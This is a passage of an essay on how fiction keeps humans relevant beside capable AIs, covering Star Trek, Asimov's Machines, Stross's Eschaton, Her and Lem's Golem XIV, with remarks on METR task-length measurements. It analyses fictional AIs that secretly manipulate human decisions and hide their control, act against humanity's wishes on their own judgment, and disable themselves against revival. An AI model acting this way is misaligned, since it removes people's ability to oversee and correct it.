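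A superintelligent Enterprise computer could hardly let Picard fight the battles. If it waited for him to notice a torpedo and order a turn, people might die. Picard could reasonably keep his authority over the mission, but he would lose many of the scenes in which his quick decisions save the ship.

### Assistants that carry on alone

The *Enterprise* computer generally waits for an order, carries it out and waits for the next. Real assistants had moved beyond this by late 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete about half the time. Task length is measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

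In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurement in November 2026 with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. By then, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year.

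A model that can do this doesn't need an order for each step, so an assistant that can only wait for its next instruction is already out of date. A user can ask for a program, and the model will plan, write, test and debug it. A person usually still chooses the goal, so the model's initiative is mostly in how to reach it.

Current models do have limits, but different ones from those of the fictional helpers. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Faisal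 also cites the investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data from Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of real-world tasks that models could complete 80% of the time. He got about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, while extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher.

Pulaski saw a similar limit in Data. She granted that he had vast knowledge but said his circuits would short out if he met a truly original mystery. The models' limits are changing, however. Newsroom America reports that Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the evaluation-design task, where models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". C-3PO, by contrast, doesn't get noticeably better at anything in more than 60 years of story, from *The Phantom Menace* to *The Rise of Skywalker*. A writer who gives an AI the limits of a 2026 model in a story set decades later has to explain why those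 limits haven't changed.

### Limits that somebody chose

A defender of these stories could reply that people also limit real AIs on purpose. Companies train models to refuse certain requests and often make them ask permission before taking a risky step. An unexplained limit on screen may reflect a similar rule, so familiar to the characters that they never mention it.

Some of the limits on droids in *Star Wars* come from their owners, who control them with restraining bolts, and others come from their programming. When the Ewoks take C-3PO for a god in *Return of the Jedi* (1983), he objects that impersonating a deity is against his programming. In *The Rise of Skywalker*, he can read an inscription in the language of the Sith, the villains of the series, but his programming forbids him to translate it for his friends. He believes the old Senate passed the rule. *Interstellar* is more open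 about such limits. Its robot TARS has an honesty setting of 90%, on the grounds that absolute honesty isn't always diplomatic or safe with emotional beings.

We can tell whether a helper is forbidden to do something or unable to do it by what happens when someone asks. C-3PO says he knows the answer but isn't allowed to give it. His friends then find a technician who can get around the rule, though doing so will erase his memory. This is roughly how we would expect people to treat a rule when the stakes are high. When La Forge asks the *Enterprise* computer for an opponent who could defeat Data, it complies at once, so if Starfleet has a rule against creating such minds, the computer isn't following it.

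Noessel's results suggest a further difficulty for the defence. For *Untold AI*, he collected manifestos about the future of AI, listed the imperatives in them, and found that the films and shows reflected 22 and left out 27. Many of the missing ones concern how people might keep an AI within limits. They include calls for AIs that state how confident they are and explain their reasoning, for a right to have a human review an AI's decision, and for ways of measuring when an AI is becoming dangerous. Noessel also notices that BB-8 is plainly good but that films rarely explain why such a machine is good. Films also rarely explain why it isn't in charge.

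He blames this partly on the difficulty of building an interesting story around an AI that just works, though he thinks such an AI could stay in the background and have interesting effects on the world. A story about monitoring also has to explain the AI and then the monitor without boring everyone. But one of his own suggestions shows how a rule could supply a plot. A human jurist who hears appeals against an AI judge's decisions discovers that the judge was secretly convicted of a "mind crime" against her and replaced by another AI. The new judge can't take over her job, however capable it is, because people who appeal have a right to a human hearing.

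## Asimov's Machines, the Eschaton and other AIs that choose not to interfere

A writer can also keep a superintelligence fully capable and within reach, but have it choose not to intervene. In the plague example, the AI knows the cure and keeps quiet, so the doctor has to find it herself. This gives her plenty to do, but readers will want to know why a benevolent AI would let 1,000 people die every day.

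### Starfleet's rule against helping

The best-known rule of this sort, the Prime Directive in *Star Trek*, applies to people rather than machines. It forbids crews from Starfleet, the exploration service, to interfere with the natural development of other civilisations. Characters paraphrased the rule for more than fifty years before its text appeared on screen in a 2021 episode of *Star Trek: Prodigy*. If a society hasn't reached a certain level of development, crews may not identify themselves, mention space or other worlds, or affect its social, cultural or technological development. Crews must study the laws and customs of more advanced societies before making contact, and still may not interfere in their development.

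In "The Omega Glory" (1968), Captain Kirk says that a captain would give his life, and even his crew, rather than violate the Prime Directive. But *Strange New Worlds 101*, on the official *Star Trek* site, says that most captains, including Kirk, are rather "laissez-faire" about it. SlashFilm's *Here's How Many Star Trek Starfleet Regulations Kirk Violated As Captain* quotes a 2023 comic in which Spock says that Kirk broke 234 regulations, disobeyed direct orders 19 times and violated the Prime Directive several times more than that.

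William Shatner, who played Kirk, told Popverse that "if the starship didn't interfere, you wouldn't have a story". The novelist Una McCormack agrees in Den of Geek's *Star Trek: Starfleet's Number One Rule Is Also Its Most Complicated*, saying that a captain who saw a planet without spaceships and moved on would make for a very short episode. *Star Trek* follows the powerful side, so the story starts when the crew break the rule against interfering. A writer who wants humans to matter alongside a superintelligence needs the powerful side to keep that rule. If *Star Trek* followed a doctor on the planet below, she would be needed only as long as Starfleet stayed out.

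In "Pen Pals" (1989), Data spends weeks talking by radio to Sarjenka, a little girl whose planet is breaking up. Picard gathers his officers to decide whether to save it. Tor.com's rewatch (2011) calls their debate possibly the best discussion of the Prime Directive in any *Star Trek* episode. When Dr Pulaski argues for an exception, Picard asks whether she would make another for an epidemic, and she says yes. He then asks about a war, and about a government that enslaves millions, and his officers become less sure. He orders Data to end the contact, but relents when they all hear Sarjenka's voice. The crew save the planet, and Pulaski erases the girl's memory of them.

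The epidemic is a clear case for intervening, even though Picard is right that the line is hard to draw. "Homeward" (1994) contains an even clearer one, a planet that will lose its atmosphere in 38 hours. Picard sends his officer Worf down alone, but first has him surgically altered to look like a local, which Tor.com's rewatch of "Homeward" (2013) criticizes as a waste of time they don't have. Picard then refuses to rescue anybody, and Worf's foster brother has to smuggle one village aboard. The Directive is meant to protect a society's development, but this society will die out if nobody intervenes.

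*Star Trek: Enterprise*, a prequel set before the Directive exists, comes closest to the plague example. In "Dear Doctor" (2002), the Valakians are dying of a genetic disease and ask for help. The ship's doctor finds a cure but argues against giving it to them, because a second species on the planet may never reach its potential while the Valakians survive. The captain gives them medicine for the symptoms and leaves. Respect for the Valakians' choices can hardly be his reason, since they asked for a cure.

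### The Machines and human pride

Isaac Asimov's robots are less free to stay out of human affairs. The first of his Three Laws of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm, so a robot that knew a cure would have to reveal it. In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot* (1950), four giant computers called the Machines, one for each region of the Earth, run the world economy under this law.

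Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, is worried because things have started to go slightly wrong. World Steel has produced too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late and a Spanish mercury mine has fallen short. The Machines supposedly can't make mistakes, so he visits the four officials who run the regions. The one in Shanghai, who is responsible for the welfare of half the people on Earth, calmly says his own job is largely a sinecure. The one in Ottawa thinks people still matter. He says no Machine can replace the cotton buyers who grade a bale by pulling out a tuft and feeling it, because the buyers themselves can't explain how they do it.

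Byerley finds that people connected with several of the failures belong to the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful men who dislike the Machines. He concludes that they are ignoring the Machines' advice to discredit them, and he plans to outlaw the Society. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him he is mistaken. A Machine treats each act of disobedience as data, so it learns how far a particular executive will stray from its advice. It then skews the advice just enough that he still does the right thing.

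The errors must therefore be deliberate. Calvin reasons that because the Machines work for everyone, their First Law protects humanity as a whole. Economic disruption would harm humanity most, and the most likely cause would be the destruction of the Machines. So the Machines are easing their opponents out of important positions, as gently as they can. An engineer loses the canal project, and a factory owner goes bankrupt and takes a lesser job at his competitor's plant. The Machines won't explain this, because learning that they run everything "may make us unhappy and may hurt our pride".

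The Machines interfere constantly but don't let anyone see it. Asimov keeps the first three of the four conditions, since the Machines are capable, well-meaning and free to act, but gives up the fourth, human relevance. Calvin predicts that Byerley will be hampered at every turn if he moves against the Society. He and Calvin can only work out what is going on, so Asimov builds the story as a mystery in which the detective discovers that nothing is wrong.

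Byerley calls this horrible, because mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had any, since economic forces, the climate and the fortunes of war had always decided its future. But people can learn how the weather works and plant their crops accordingly, and the weather won't change in response. By contrast, an executive who found out exactly how a Machine skewed its advice would gain nothing, because the Machine would take his discovery into account.

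### The Machines retire, and Daneel carries on

Asimov reconsidered the Machines in "...That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), reprinted in *The Complete Robot*. About a century after their time, Keith Harriman, the research director of a robot company, recalls that they solved the ecological crisis threatening human society and then "phased themselves out". They had reasoned that staying would make them a crutch and so harm people. The First Law therefore required them to shut down, whereas in the 1950 story they had taken it to mean that they must preserve themselves for humanity's sake, doing as little harm to their opponents as they could.

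The two conclusions can be reconciled, since the Machines' help did more good while humanity still needed it. Harriman still thinks the Machines were wrong to retreat, because it reinforced people's fear that any artificial man would turn on its creator. He has robots to sell, so he isn't a neutral judge. But if he is right, the Machines failed to predict how the whole human race would react to their leaving, even though they could predict how far one executive would disobey them. Harriman secretly asks an advanced robot, George Ten, how to win the public over. George Ten asks to consult an earlier model, George Nine, and the two robots privately decide that they are the human beings whom the Laws should put first.

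In *Robots and Empire* (1985), the robots Daneel Olivaw and Giskard Reventlov turn the Machines' principle into a Zeroth Law that outranks the other three laws: a robot may not harm humanity or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm. Giskard, who can read and alter minds, follows this law by letting a villain slowly make the Earth radioactive, because he believes that people will then leave and settle the galaxy. He can't be sure he is right, and the doubt destroys his brain. Before he shuts down, he gives his mental powers to Daneel, who spends about 20,000 years secretly guiding history. In *Prelude to Foundation* (1988), Daneel is an emperor's chief minister under one name and a journalist under another, and he steers the mathematician Hari Seldon into developing a science that can predict the behaviour of whole societies.

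Giskard dies because he can't be sure his choice is good for humanity, and the difficulty is a real one. A robot can't see whether humanity is better off the way it can see whether a man is bleeding, and a mistake may kill millions. Daneel never fully overcomes the problem either, which is why Asimov's later novels need Golan Trevize, a human with a gift for making the right decision. This uncertainty is a better reason for an AI to hold back than human pride. It ought to make an AI hesitate before poisoning a planet, but not before curing a plague, because we don't need a theory of humanity's ultimate good to know that the cure would help.

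### The Eschaton's one rule

In *Singularity Sky* (2003), Charles Stross gives his superintelligence a much simpler motive, self-preservation. The Eschaton emerges from Earth's computer networks in the twenty-first century, removes most of the planet's people in a day and scatters them among distant worlds. In a message, it tells them that it is not their god and forbids them to violate causality in its past. Faster-than-light ships can be used as time machines in the novel, so somebody could go back and prevent the Eschaton from existing. It punishes violations with enough force to destroy inhabited worlds, but otherwise leaves people alone.

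This leaves humans free to govern themselves, even badly. The New Republic, a repressive state that limits its colonies to roughly nineteenth-century technology, sends a war fleet to defend one of them and plans to gain time by bending the Eschaton's rule. Martin Springfield, an engineer on the flagship, secretly works for the Eschaton and sabotages the ship's drive. Rachel Mansour, a United Nations agent, is also aboard to stop the plan because she fears what the Eschaton might do to bystanders.

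The fleet's enemy, the Festival, shows no restraint. It is a travelling civilisation that drops telephones from the sky and grants callers whatever they want, including its own technology, if they can entertain it. The colony's economy and government soon collapse. Stross portrays neither the Festival, which gives people almost everything they ask for, nor the Eschaton, which gives them almost nothing, as particularly kind.

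### A plague and a bad marriage

In these stories, AIs hold back out of self-interest, respect for people's autonomy, or the belief that helping people harms them. We can test these reasons on the plague and on a smaller case, in which a woman named Anna is about to marry and the AI can predict that the marriage will make her miserable.

An AI that acts from self-interest would treat the two cases alike. The Eschaton would ignore both, though it might stop the wedding if Anna's daughter was going to build a time machine. A writer can easily apply this motive consistently. But an AI that lets 30,000 people die in a month because saving them wouldn't benefit it isn't benevolent, so the writer has changed the second of the four conditions as well as the third.

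Respect for autonomy is a good reason to let Anna marry. The choice is hers, and the marriage may be worth more to her because she chose it. But the AI can still warn her. A friend who could see what was coming would probably do so, and if Anna was willing to listen, the warning would give her more control over her life. The plague patients never chose to be infected, and nearly all of them would accept a cure. If some adults refused treatment, the AI could respect their refusal and still treat everyone else.

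Whether help does harm depends on the case. Picard says in "Symbiosis" (1988) that interference in less developed civilisations has invariably had disastrous results, however well-intentioned it was. "Whistlespeak", a 2024 episode of *Star Trek: Discovery*, partly supports him. The Denobulans, a spacefaring people, have secretly given a planet five weather-control towers disguised as mountains. Four have broken down, and the inhabitants, who don't know what the last one is, make human sacrifices to bring rain. But the planet would be worse off without the tower. The Denobulans' mistake was to help in secret and leave nobody able to do repairs, and the crew of the *Discovery* correct it by telling the inhabitants the truth.

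Anna might likewise learn something from a bad marriage that no warning could teach her, though it would be a painful way to learn. An AI would be justified in withholding the plague cure only if releasing it would do more harm than 1,000 deaths a day. People might forget how to practise medicine if an AI cured everything, but it could release this cure and keep the medical schools open. Asimov's Machines do fairly well on this test because they retired only after dealing with the ecological crisis.

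### God and the plague

Theologians have worked on a version of this question for much longer than novelists have, asking why people suffer if God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. Applied to an AI, those three attributes are roughly the first three of the four conditions. The best-known answer is that even God can't give people free will and also guarantee that they will always choose well, and that a world with free people in it may be worth the harm they do.

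Critics have long objected that this accounts for murder better than for disease, since a virus has no free will to respect. It likewise explains staying out of Anna's marriage better than it explains allowing the plague. Some theologians reply that hardship builds character, which resembles the idea that help does harm. But a plague also kills infants, who have no time to benefit. Others hold that human beings can't expect to understand God's reasons. Calvin takes this view of the Machines when she tells Byerley that only they know what is good for humanity. She may be right, but the same argument could defend any tyrant who kept his plans secret.

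The comparison is limited because a believer asks whether a good God could have allowed plagues that really happen, whereas a novelist invents the plague, usually because the plot needs one. An in-story reason for the AI's restraint has to work even for a reader who knows the plague was invented for the plot.

### Better rules in place of constant help

Yudkowsky looks for a middle way in *Free to Optimize* (2009). He worries that people who can count on help from a much stronger mind may stop trying, as some children with large trust funds do. He also worries that the help may be so thorough that people's choices no longer affect what happens to them.

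Yudkowsky illustrates the second effect with an AI that wants a certain man to make at least $1,000,000. It correctly predicts that he will earn $999,750 by himself, so it gives him $250. His work makes no difference to the total, even though he seems to have earned 99.975% of it, because if he had been going to do nothing, the AI would have foreseen that and given him the whole million. Yudkowsky compares this with an AI that gives the man $1,000,000 and then leaves him alone. He ends up with $1,999,750 if he works and $1,000,000 if he doesn't. The second AI gives him 4,000 times as much as the first, yet it leaves him in control of $999,750 that he didn't control under the first.

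Asimov's Machines behave like the first AI. When an executive ignores their advice, they have already allowed for it, and the economy ends up where they wanted it. In Yudkowsky's view, hiding this from him doesn't help, because people can want to steer their own lives, not just to believe they do.

His tentative solution is for the AI to improve the rules of the world and then stop meddling. Gravity makes no exceptions, so people learn how it works and build their aeroplanes accordingly, rather than praying to it. The new rules would also have to be stable, and simple enough for people to understand and use. The AI might make it impossible for any infection to kill, for example, and Anna could still marry whoever she liked. The Eschaton's ban on time travel is about as stable and public as a law of nature, but it doesn't make anyone's life better.

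One commenter on the essay raised the serious objection that the rules people would want concern complicated things, such as health and safety, and might have to be so complex that applying them would take intelligence. To enforce "No infection may kill," for example, something would have to tell an infection from the useful bacteria in the gut, and decide whether a frail man died of pneumonia or of old age. The meddling god might therefore return as the interpreter of the rules.

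Yudkowsky also puts an important limit on his own argument. A character in the essay who defends self-reliance says that if he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't care whether he or the AI found the cure. He wants to be responsible for how his own life goes, but he doesn't extend this to curing other people's tumours. A good doctor would presumably feel the same about the plague, and would be delighted to find a vaccine already available.

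### When restraint is part of kindness

Within these limits, the case for a restrained AI is strong. If people value running their own lives, an AI that wanted what was good for them would want them to do so. Good parents let a child lose at chess, and a good doctor accepts a competent patient's refusal of surgery. An AI that arranged every career and marriage for the best might be less benevolent than one that gave advice when people asked for it. A restrained AI's refusal to interfere can therefore follow from its benevolence, and a writer who portrays one hasn't distorted its character to make room for a plot.

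Companies that build AI now say something similar about their own products. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its public description of how its models should behave around five values, including human agency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from earlier in the year, goes further and says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. OpenAI's reason is that it values human autonomy and would otherwise have to settle moral questions on a very broad scale. Asimov's Machines, which pursue humanity's good without telling anyone, are close to what OpenAI is trying to avoid.

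None of this would justify withholding a cure. The same document lists minimising harm among its values, and a model that strengthened people's ability to act would give the doctor the vaccine as soon as she asked for it. The difficult cases lie between the plague and the marriage, and the document may not help much with those. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks the new version differs little in philosophy from the old one. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, he complains that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they don't teach a model what to do in a hard case (Mowshowitz, 2026).

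### Restraint that stops where the plot needs danger

An AI that held back to protect human independence would still cure the plague and warn Anna, but it would leave the crossword alone. Adventure writers need nearly the opposite, an AI that leaves the serious dangers to people. If an AI has already abolished hunger and cancer, and starts to worry about human independence only when a villain releases a virus, concern for independence can't explain why it holds back then.

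The exceptions to the Prime Directive also follow the needs of the plot. The captain in "Whistlespeak" breaks it when the inhabitants are about to sacrifice an officer who is her friend. In *Star Trek Into Darkness* (2013), Kirk lets the people of a planet see his ship because Spock will otherwise die in a volcano. Yet according to "Homeward", Starfleet has let 60 races die out rather than interfere. Loyalty to friends may explain these captains' choices, but it can't justify a rule that lets whole peoples die while members of the cast are usually saved.

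Stross largely escapes this criticism, because his Eschaton announces its one rule before the plot begins and never claims to be kind. The criticism applies more to Asimov's Daneel. Asimov's *Foundation* stories of the 1940s follow the fall of a galactic empire. In one of them, published in 1945, before Asimov had invented Daneel, a mutant called the Mule conquers much of the galaxy by controlling people's emotions. Daneel has similar powers and has been looking after humanity for thousands of years, but he doesn't intervene to stop the Mule.

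## Her and other stories in which the AIs leave

If the AI leaves, the writer has to explain its absence only once, instead of explaining why it holds back every time somebody is in trouble. Asimov's Machines phased themselves out between stories, but Spike Jonze's *Her*, a 2013 film from a 2011 script, ends with the AIs' departure.

### 8,316 conversations

Theodore Twombly lives in a near-future Los Angeles and writes other people's personal letters for a living. His marriage is ending and he is lonely. He buys a new operating system that Elements Software advertises as a consciousness. It names itself Samantha after reading a book of 180,000 baby names in a fiftieth of a second. She sorts his email, proofreads his letters and becomes his girlfriend.

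In the last act, Theodore and Samantha are on holiday in a cabin in the snow. Samantha has been talking to an artificial version of Alan Watts, a philosopher who died in the 1970s. A group of operating systems created it from his writings. She tells Theodore that she is changing faster now and finds it unsettling. Then she asks whether he minds if she and Watts communicate "post-verbally". Theodore hears tones and static, and disconnects.

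Back in the city, Theodore calls Samantha from work and gets the message "Operating System Not Found". He runs into the street, falls, and reaches the subway steps before she calls back. She had shut down to install an upgrade that she wrote with other operating systems, which lets them "move past matter as our processing platform". He watches the crowd go by and asks whether she is talking to anyone else. She is talking to 8,316 others and is in love with 641. She says this began in the last few weeks and makes her love him more. He tells her she is either his or not his, and she says she is both.

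When they next talk properly, Samantha asks Theodore to lie down with her, and for once she is talking to nobody else. She tells him that all the operating systems are leaving. She compares their life together to a book she loves but now reads so slowly that the spaces between the words are almost infinite, and she says she is living in those spaces. She can't easily explain where she is going, but she asks him to come and find her if he ever gets there.

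Theodore wakes in the dark and knocks on the door of his friend Amy, whose operating system, Ellie, has gone too. He dictates a letter to his ex-wife, Catherine, in which he apologises for everything he needed her to be. He and Amy sit on the roof of their building and watch the sun come up.

### A very small share of her attention

Jonze read the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil during his research, according to The Independent's *Spike Jonze interview*. Kurzweil admired most of the film but not its ending. He thought Samantha improved too fast. He expected AI to reach human level in about 2029 and then roughly double in capability each year, whereas the film seems to cover a year or less.

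Kurzweil's better objection, which doesn't depend on any dates, is that he sees no reason why Samantha had to leave. As the AIs grow, their human friends take up a smaller share of their ability, so she could keep seeing Theodore with a trivial part of her mind. She started out as his assistant and therapist, and he still needs both.

Suppose Theodore takes up all of Samantha's capacity on the day he installs her. After her capacity doubles once he takes up half, after two doublings a quarter, and after ten 1/1,024, or slightly under 0.1%. Ten doublings would take ten years at Kurzweil's rate, but Samantha seems to have passed that point already. If each of her conversations needs as much capacity as the first did, talking to Theodore and 8,316 others at once requires about 13 doublings. Theodore then gets 1/8,317 of her capacity, and the same share of a person's sixteen-hour day is about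 seven seconds.

Samantha's image of the book suggests a reply. Perhaps much of her growth has been in speed. If she thought 1,024 times as fast as she used to, ten minutes of conversation with Theodore would feel to her like a week, most of it silence. That could make anyone restless. But she can evidently do thousands of other things during the silences, much as people do something else while a kettle boils.

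### No copies and no redundancies

The economist Robin Hanson raised two further objections in *Her Isn't Realistic*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. One is that the AIs refuse to leave copies behind. In the script, though, nobody asks for one, which is odd because software can be copied. Theodore has an especially good reason to ask, since he has just told Samantha that he wants her to himself, and a copy who talked only to him would give him that.

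The other objection is that the AIs change so little before they leave. Theodore pays a small sum for a mind more powerful than most people's and uses it mainly to chat, while he and his friends keep their well-paid jobs. His job looks especially vulnerable. A colleague calls him "Letter Writer 612", so the company may employ hundreds of letter writers. Samantha corrects a batch of his letters in moments. Later she chooses the best of his old ones, arranges them as a book and sends it to a publisher, who accepts it and praises the selection. His employer could presumably have her write the letters too.

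Hanson compares the film to a story in which drugstores sell nuclear weapons to children for $1 each, a few children use them to dig a fun cave, and then the world's supply is accidentally lost. He thinks Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* (2001) does better, because its robots are economically valuable and take people's jobs. Jonze's characters, like the crew of the *Enterprise*, keep their work partly because nobody thinks to ask the machine to do it.

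### Reasons to go

A kind AI might leave because its presence harms people, which is why Asimov's Machines retired. *Her* contains some evidence for this. Theodore panics when he can't reach Samantha for a few minutes. The Ringer's *How Prophetic Was 'Her'?* quotes a scene in which Catherine accuses him of always having wanted a wife without having to deal with anything real. After Samantha leaves, he writes Catherine the apology he owed her.

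Samantha never says that she is leaving for Theodore's own good. If the AIs were worried about dependence, disappearing together without warning would be a strange way to treat it, since doctors usually wean patients off a drug gradually. It would also be crude to treat so many different people the same way. Amy's AI friend Ellie, for example, seems to have done her nothing but good since Amy's husband left.

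A second possibility is that the AIs' wants have changed, and the film supports this one best. "This is who I am now," Samantha says, and she asks Theodore to let her go. In the cabin, Watts has been telling her that nobody is the same as they were a moment ago and that trying to be is too painful. Time's *Spike Jonze Hollywood's Lonely Boy* calls this idea a key tenet of the film. Samantha insists she still loves Theodore, so her affection has apparently survived, but other things now matter more to her.

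This explanation makes Samantha less benevolent than she seemed. If one of the 8,316 had been a doctor working on a plague, Samantha would have stopped helping and gone somewhere more interesting. Jonze avoids the problem by giving the AIs nothing so urgent to abandon. We see them leave only two people, who are both sad but safe.

The third reason answers Hanson's question about copies. A copy of Samantha from a month earlier would love Theodore, but she would also keep changing, and before long he would again learn that she loved 641 other people. To keep her, he would have to stop her from growing, which would not be loving. This is a decent argument against keeping a copy of Samantha, though viewers have to construct it themselves. It doesn't explain why the AIs couldn't have left behind a simpler program that was good at sorting email.

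Samantha can still run on a phone after moving "past matter". She has already installed the upgrade when she calls Theodore on the subway steps, and she goes on talking to him afterwards.

### Golem XIV falls silent

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem had given his machine a physical reason to leave. His *Imaginary Magnitude* includes the lectures of Golem XIV, a supercomputer that the Pentagon builds to plan wars. Golem loses interest in wars and moves to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where it lectures to invited scholars. In the last lecture, it explains that a mind's energy needs rise steeply as it grows. A mind some way above Golem's level would need an ocean to cool it, and a still higher one would turn the continents into lava. Any mind that means to keep growing must therefore leave the Earth.

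A few hours later, at 2:10 in the morning, Golem's power consumption jumps for nine minutes and then stops. The machine remains in its pit but never speaks again. Honest Annie, a more powerful computer that Golem called its cousin, falls silent the same night. Investigators find damage inside Golem, and most think it was done deliberately to prevent anyone from repairing or reviving the machines. Lem thereby closes the gap that Hanson found in *Her*, since nobody can restart Golem if it has damaged itself beyond repair.

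The heat is also a partial answer to Kurzweil, because the growth itself would kill everyone. It doesn't explain why Golem couldn't leave part of itself behind at its present size to keep lecturing. But Golem never claimed to love anybody, so it needs less of an excuse than Samantha does. Richard Popp, the MIT researcher who narrates the aftermath, writes that numbers took the place of love and pity in Golem's ethics. Golem thought it would be senseless to force people into an ideal order and futile to help people who defend themselves against help.

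A group calling itself the Humanity Salvation Squad had tried several times to blow up both machines with dynamite. First the brakes jammed on its truck, then two members came down with meningitis, and later a premature explosion killed four. Popp suspects that Annie was responsible, and in his view Annie regarded people much as people regard flies. He believes that the machines had already decided to leave, and that Golem used its last lecture to hint that humanity would not suffer the fate of troublesome flies. If he is right, leaving was a considerate act by a machine that cared very little about people.

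Popp admits that he doesn't know whether the two machines set off on a journey or destroyed themselves trying to become something greater, and hardly anyone else wants to know. After a burst of bad books and films, people go back to their daily business, and nobody visits the gallery above Golem's pit any more. Lem said in *Lem at Amazon* that readers should receive Golem's parting from humanity "with tongue in cheek".

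### The civilisation that refuses to go

In Banks's novels about the Culture, an interstellar society run by superintelligent Minds, a whole civilisation can "Sublime", which SFX's *Iain M Banks Interview* explains as departing for a new plane of existence. *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012) follows a people called the Gzilt in the last days before they Sublime. Banks told SFX that Subliming "seemed to call for an ancient secret", so he brought in the oldest person in the Culture, who links the Gzilt to the time of the Culture's founding. The departure acts as a deadline, and the characters have plenty to do before it.

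Subliming also helps to explain why the oldest and most powerful civilisations don't run the whole galaxy, since many of them have left. Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* does something similar with the civilisations that fall into the Singularity at the top of the Beyond. In both settings, the author can remove one great power and keep the others.

In *Look to Windward* (2000), Banks suggests why the Minds haven't gone as well. An AI built to be perfect, with none of its makers' outlook, always Sublimes, but the Culture's Minds stay because they have something of the Culture in them. *Her* doesn't explain what would make one AI leave and another stay. If Banks's explanation held in Theodore's world, Elements Software might have kept its customers' companions from leaving by building them differently.

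Banks would not let the Culture itself leave. In his final interview, published in the Guardian and quoted in Gizmodo's *Iain M. Banks explains why the Culture will never end*, he said that not writing a book to end the series was "a self-conscious decision", and that it would have been too easy to "lob in a series-ender". He compared the decision to the Culture's own determination to keep going, "refusing to sublimate or disappear off stage".

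He was talking only about his own books, but the complaint applies to other stories too. A writer who sends the AIs away after a few months never has to work out how people would live beside them for a thousand years, a question Banks had to face with every Culture novel.

### What leaving does for the plot

An ending in which the AIs leave lets a writer put a superintelligence in the story and still give the world back to people. For most of *Her*, Samantha is capable, affectionate and free to act. Jonze has her leave only in the last few minutes.

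Samantha's departure also spares Jonze from writing a mind much cleverer than his own, which Campbell thought nobody could do. Her lines are clear and funny while she is roughly at human level. When she gets well beyond it, we hear static, and then she leaves. When Theodore asks where she is going, she says it would be hard to explain.

After Samantha leaves, things go back almost exactly to how they were. When Theodore dictates his letter to Catherine, the same flat-voiced software that read him his email at the start of the film takes it down. The one change is that Theodore, who writes letters for a living in other people's names, has now written one in his own. Samantha could have drafted it for him, but only he could apologise. He could have done so while Samantha was still there, so her departure isn't what makes the apology matter, though it may prompt him to write.

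The return to normal doesn't look very secure. Elements Software presumably still has the program, and nothing in the script prevents it from selling a new batch the next morning. Many people would surely buy one, even if they expected it to leave within the year. The old world can last only if nobody is able to build such an AI again or people decide not to, and *Her* ends before either question comes up. Vinge's Zones don't have this weakness because they are a law of nature.

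The essay *Samantha Leaves* interprets Samantha's disappearance as a sign that human dominance continues, for an audience that wants people to stay in control of the nonhuman. By the last scene, people are again the cleverest minds in Los Angeles, but it is hard to call this control. The AIs decided to leave and told their users afterwards or at the last minute, and nobody could have made them stay.

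### A story about a break-up

These objections may all miss the point. *Spike Jonze*, an interview in The Irish Times, calls *Her* "the perfect break-up movie". Jonze told Monks Kaufman (2014), in an interview for Little White Lies, that the idea came from bantering briefly with a chatbot. It stayed a paragraph on his hard drive for a couple of years, until he started to think of it as a film about a relationship.

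When Rotten Tomatoes asked Spike Jonze about the farewell scene, in which the camera drifts through specks of dust while Samantha talks about the spaces between the words, he said he was hesitant to explain that much (*Perchance to Electric Dream*, 2014). He called our relationship with technology the film's setting rather than its subject, and said he hadn't been trying to make "a predictive movie". He also liked somebody's suggestion that the film was about evolution, and in Roger's Movie Nation's *Spike Jonze solves loneliness with technology in Her* (2013) he applied the idea to "one man evolving in his life" as well as to the species.

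If *Her* is about a break-up, the weakness of Samantha's explanation is a virtue. People who leave often say that they have changed, that they still love the other person and that they can't fully explain why they are going. Kurzweil found Samantha's explanation unconvincing, as many people do when they hear a similar one from a husband or wife. The 641 others can stand for the discovery that a partner has a life elsewhere. *"Disembedded Buddhism" in a Techno-Global Cosmology* argues that Samantha is no longer an individual in the usual sense and so can't fit into an exclusive relationship. Her condition is strange, but people also find that they can't fit into such a relationship. Theodore's letter suggests that his marriage ended in a similar way, since he tells Catherine that they "grew up together" and wishes her well, whoever she becomes.

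Hanson could accept most of this. He was answering people who praised *Her* as a realistic portrayal of AI, and he granted that it might accurately show how someone would respond to this particular kind of AI. Since Jonze says he wasn't predicting anything, the two hardly disagree. In NPR's *Spike Jonze Opens His Heart for Her* (2013), Jonze objected to intellectual questions about the film because they are "only half the story", but he didn't dismiss them entirely.

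The break-up reading works very well for Theodore and Samantha, but less well for the other operating systems, which all leave at the same time, whatever relationship each had with its user. Ellie and Amy, for example, were friends, and friends usually stay in touch after one of them moves abroad.

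## The Culture and why its stories happen at the borders

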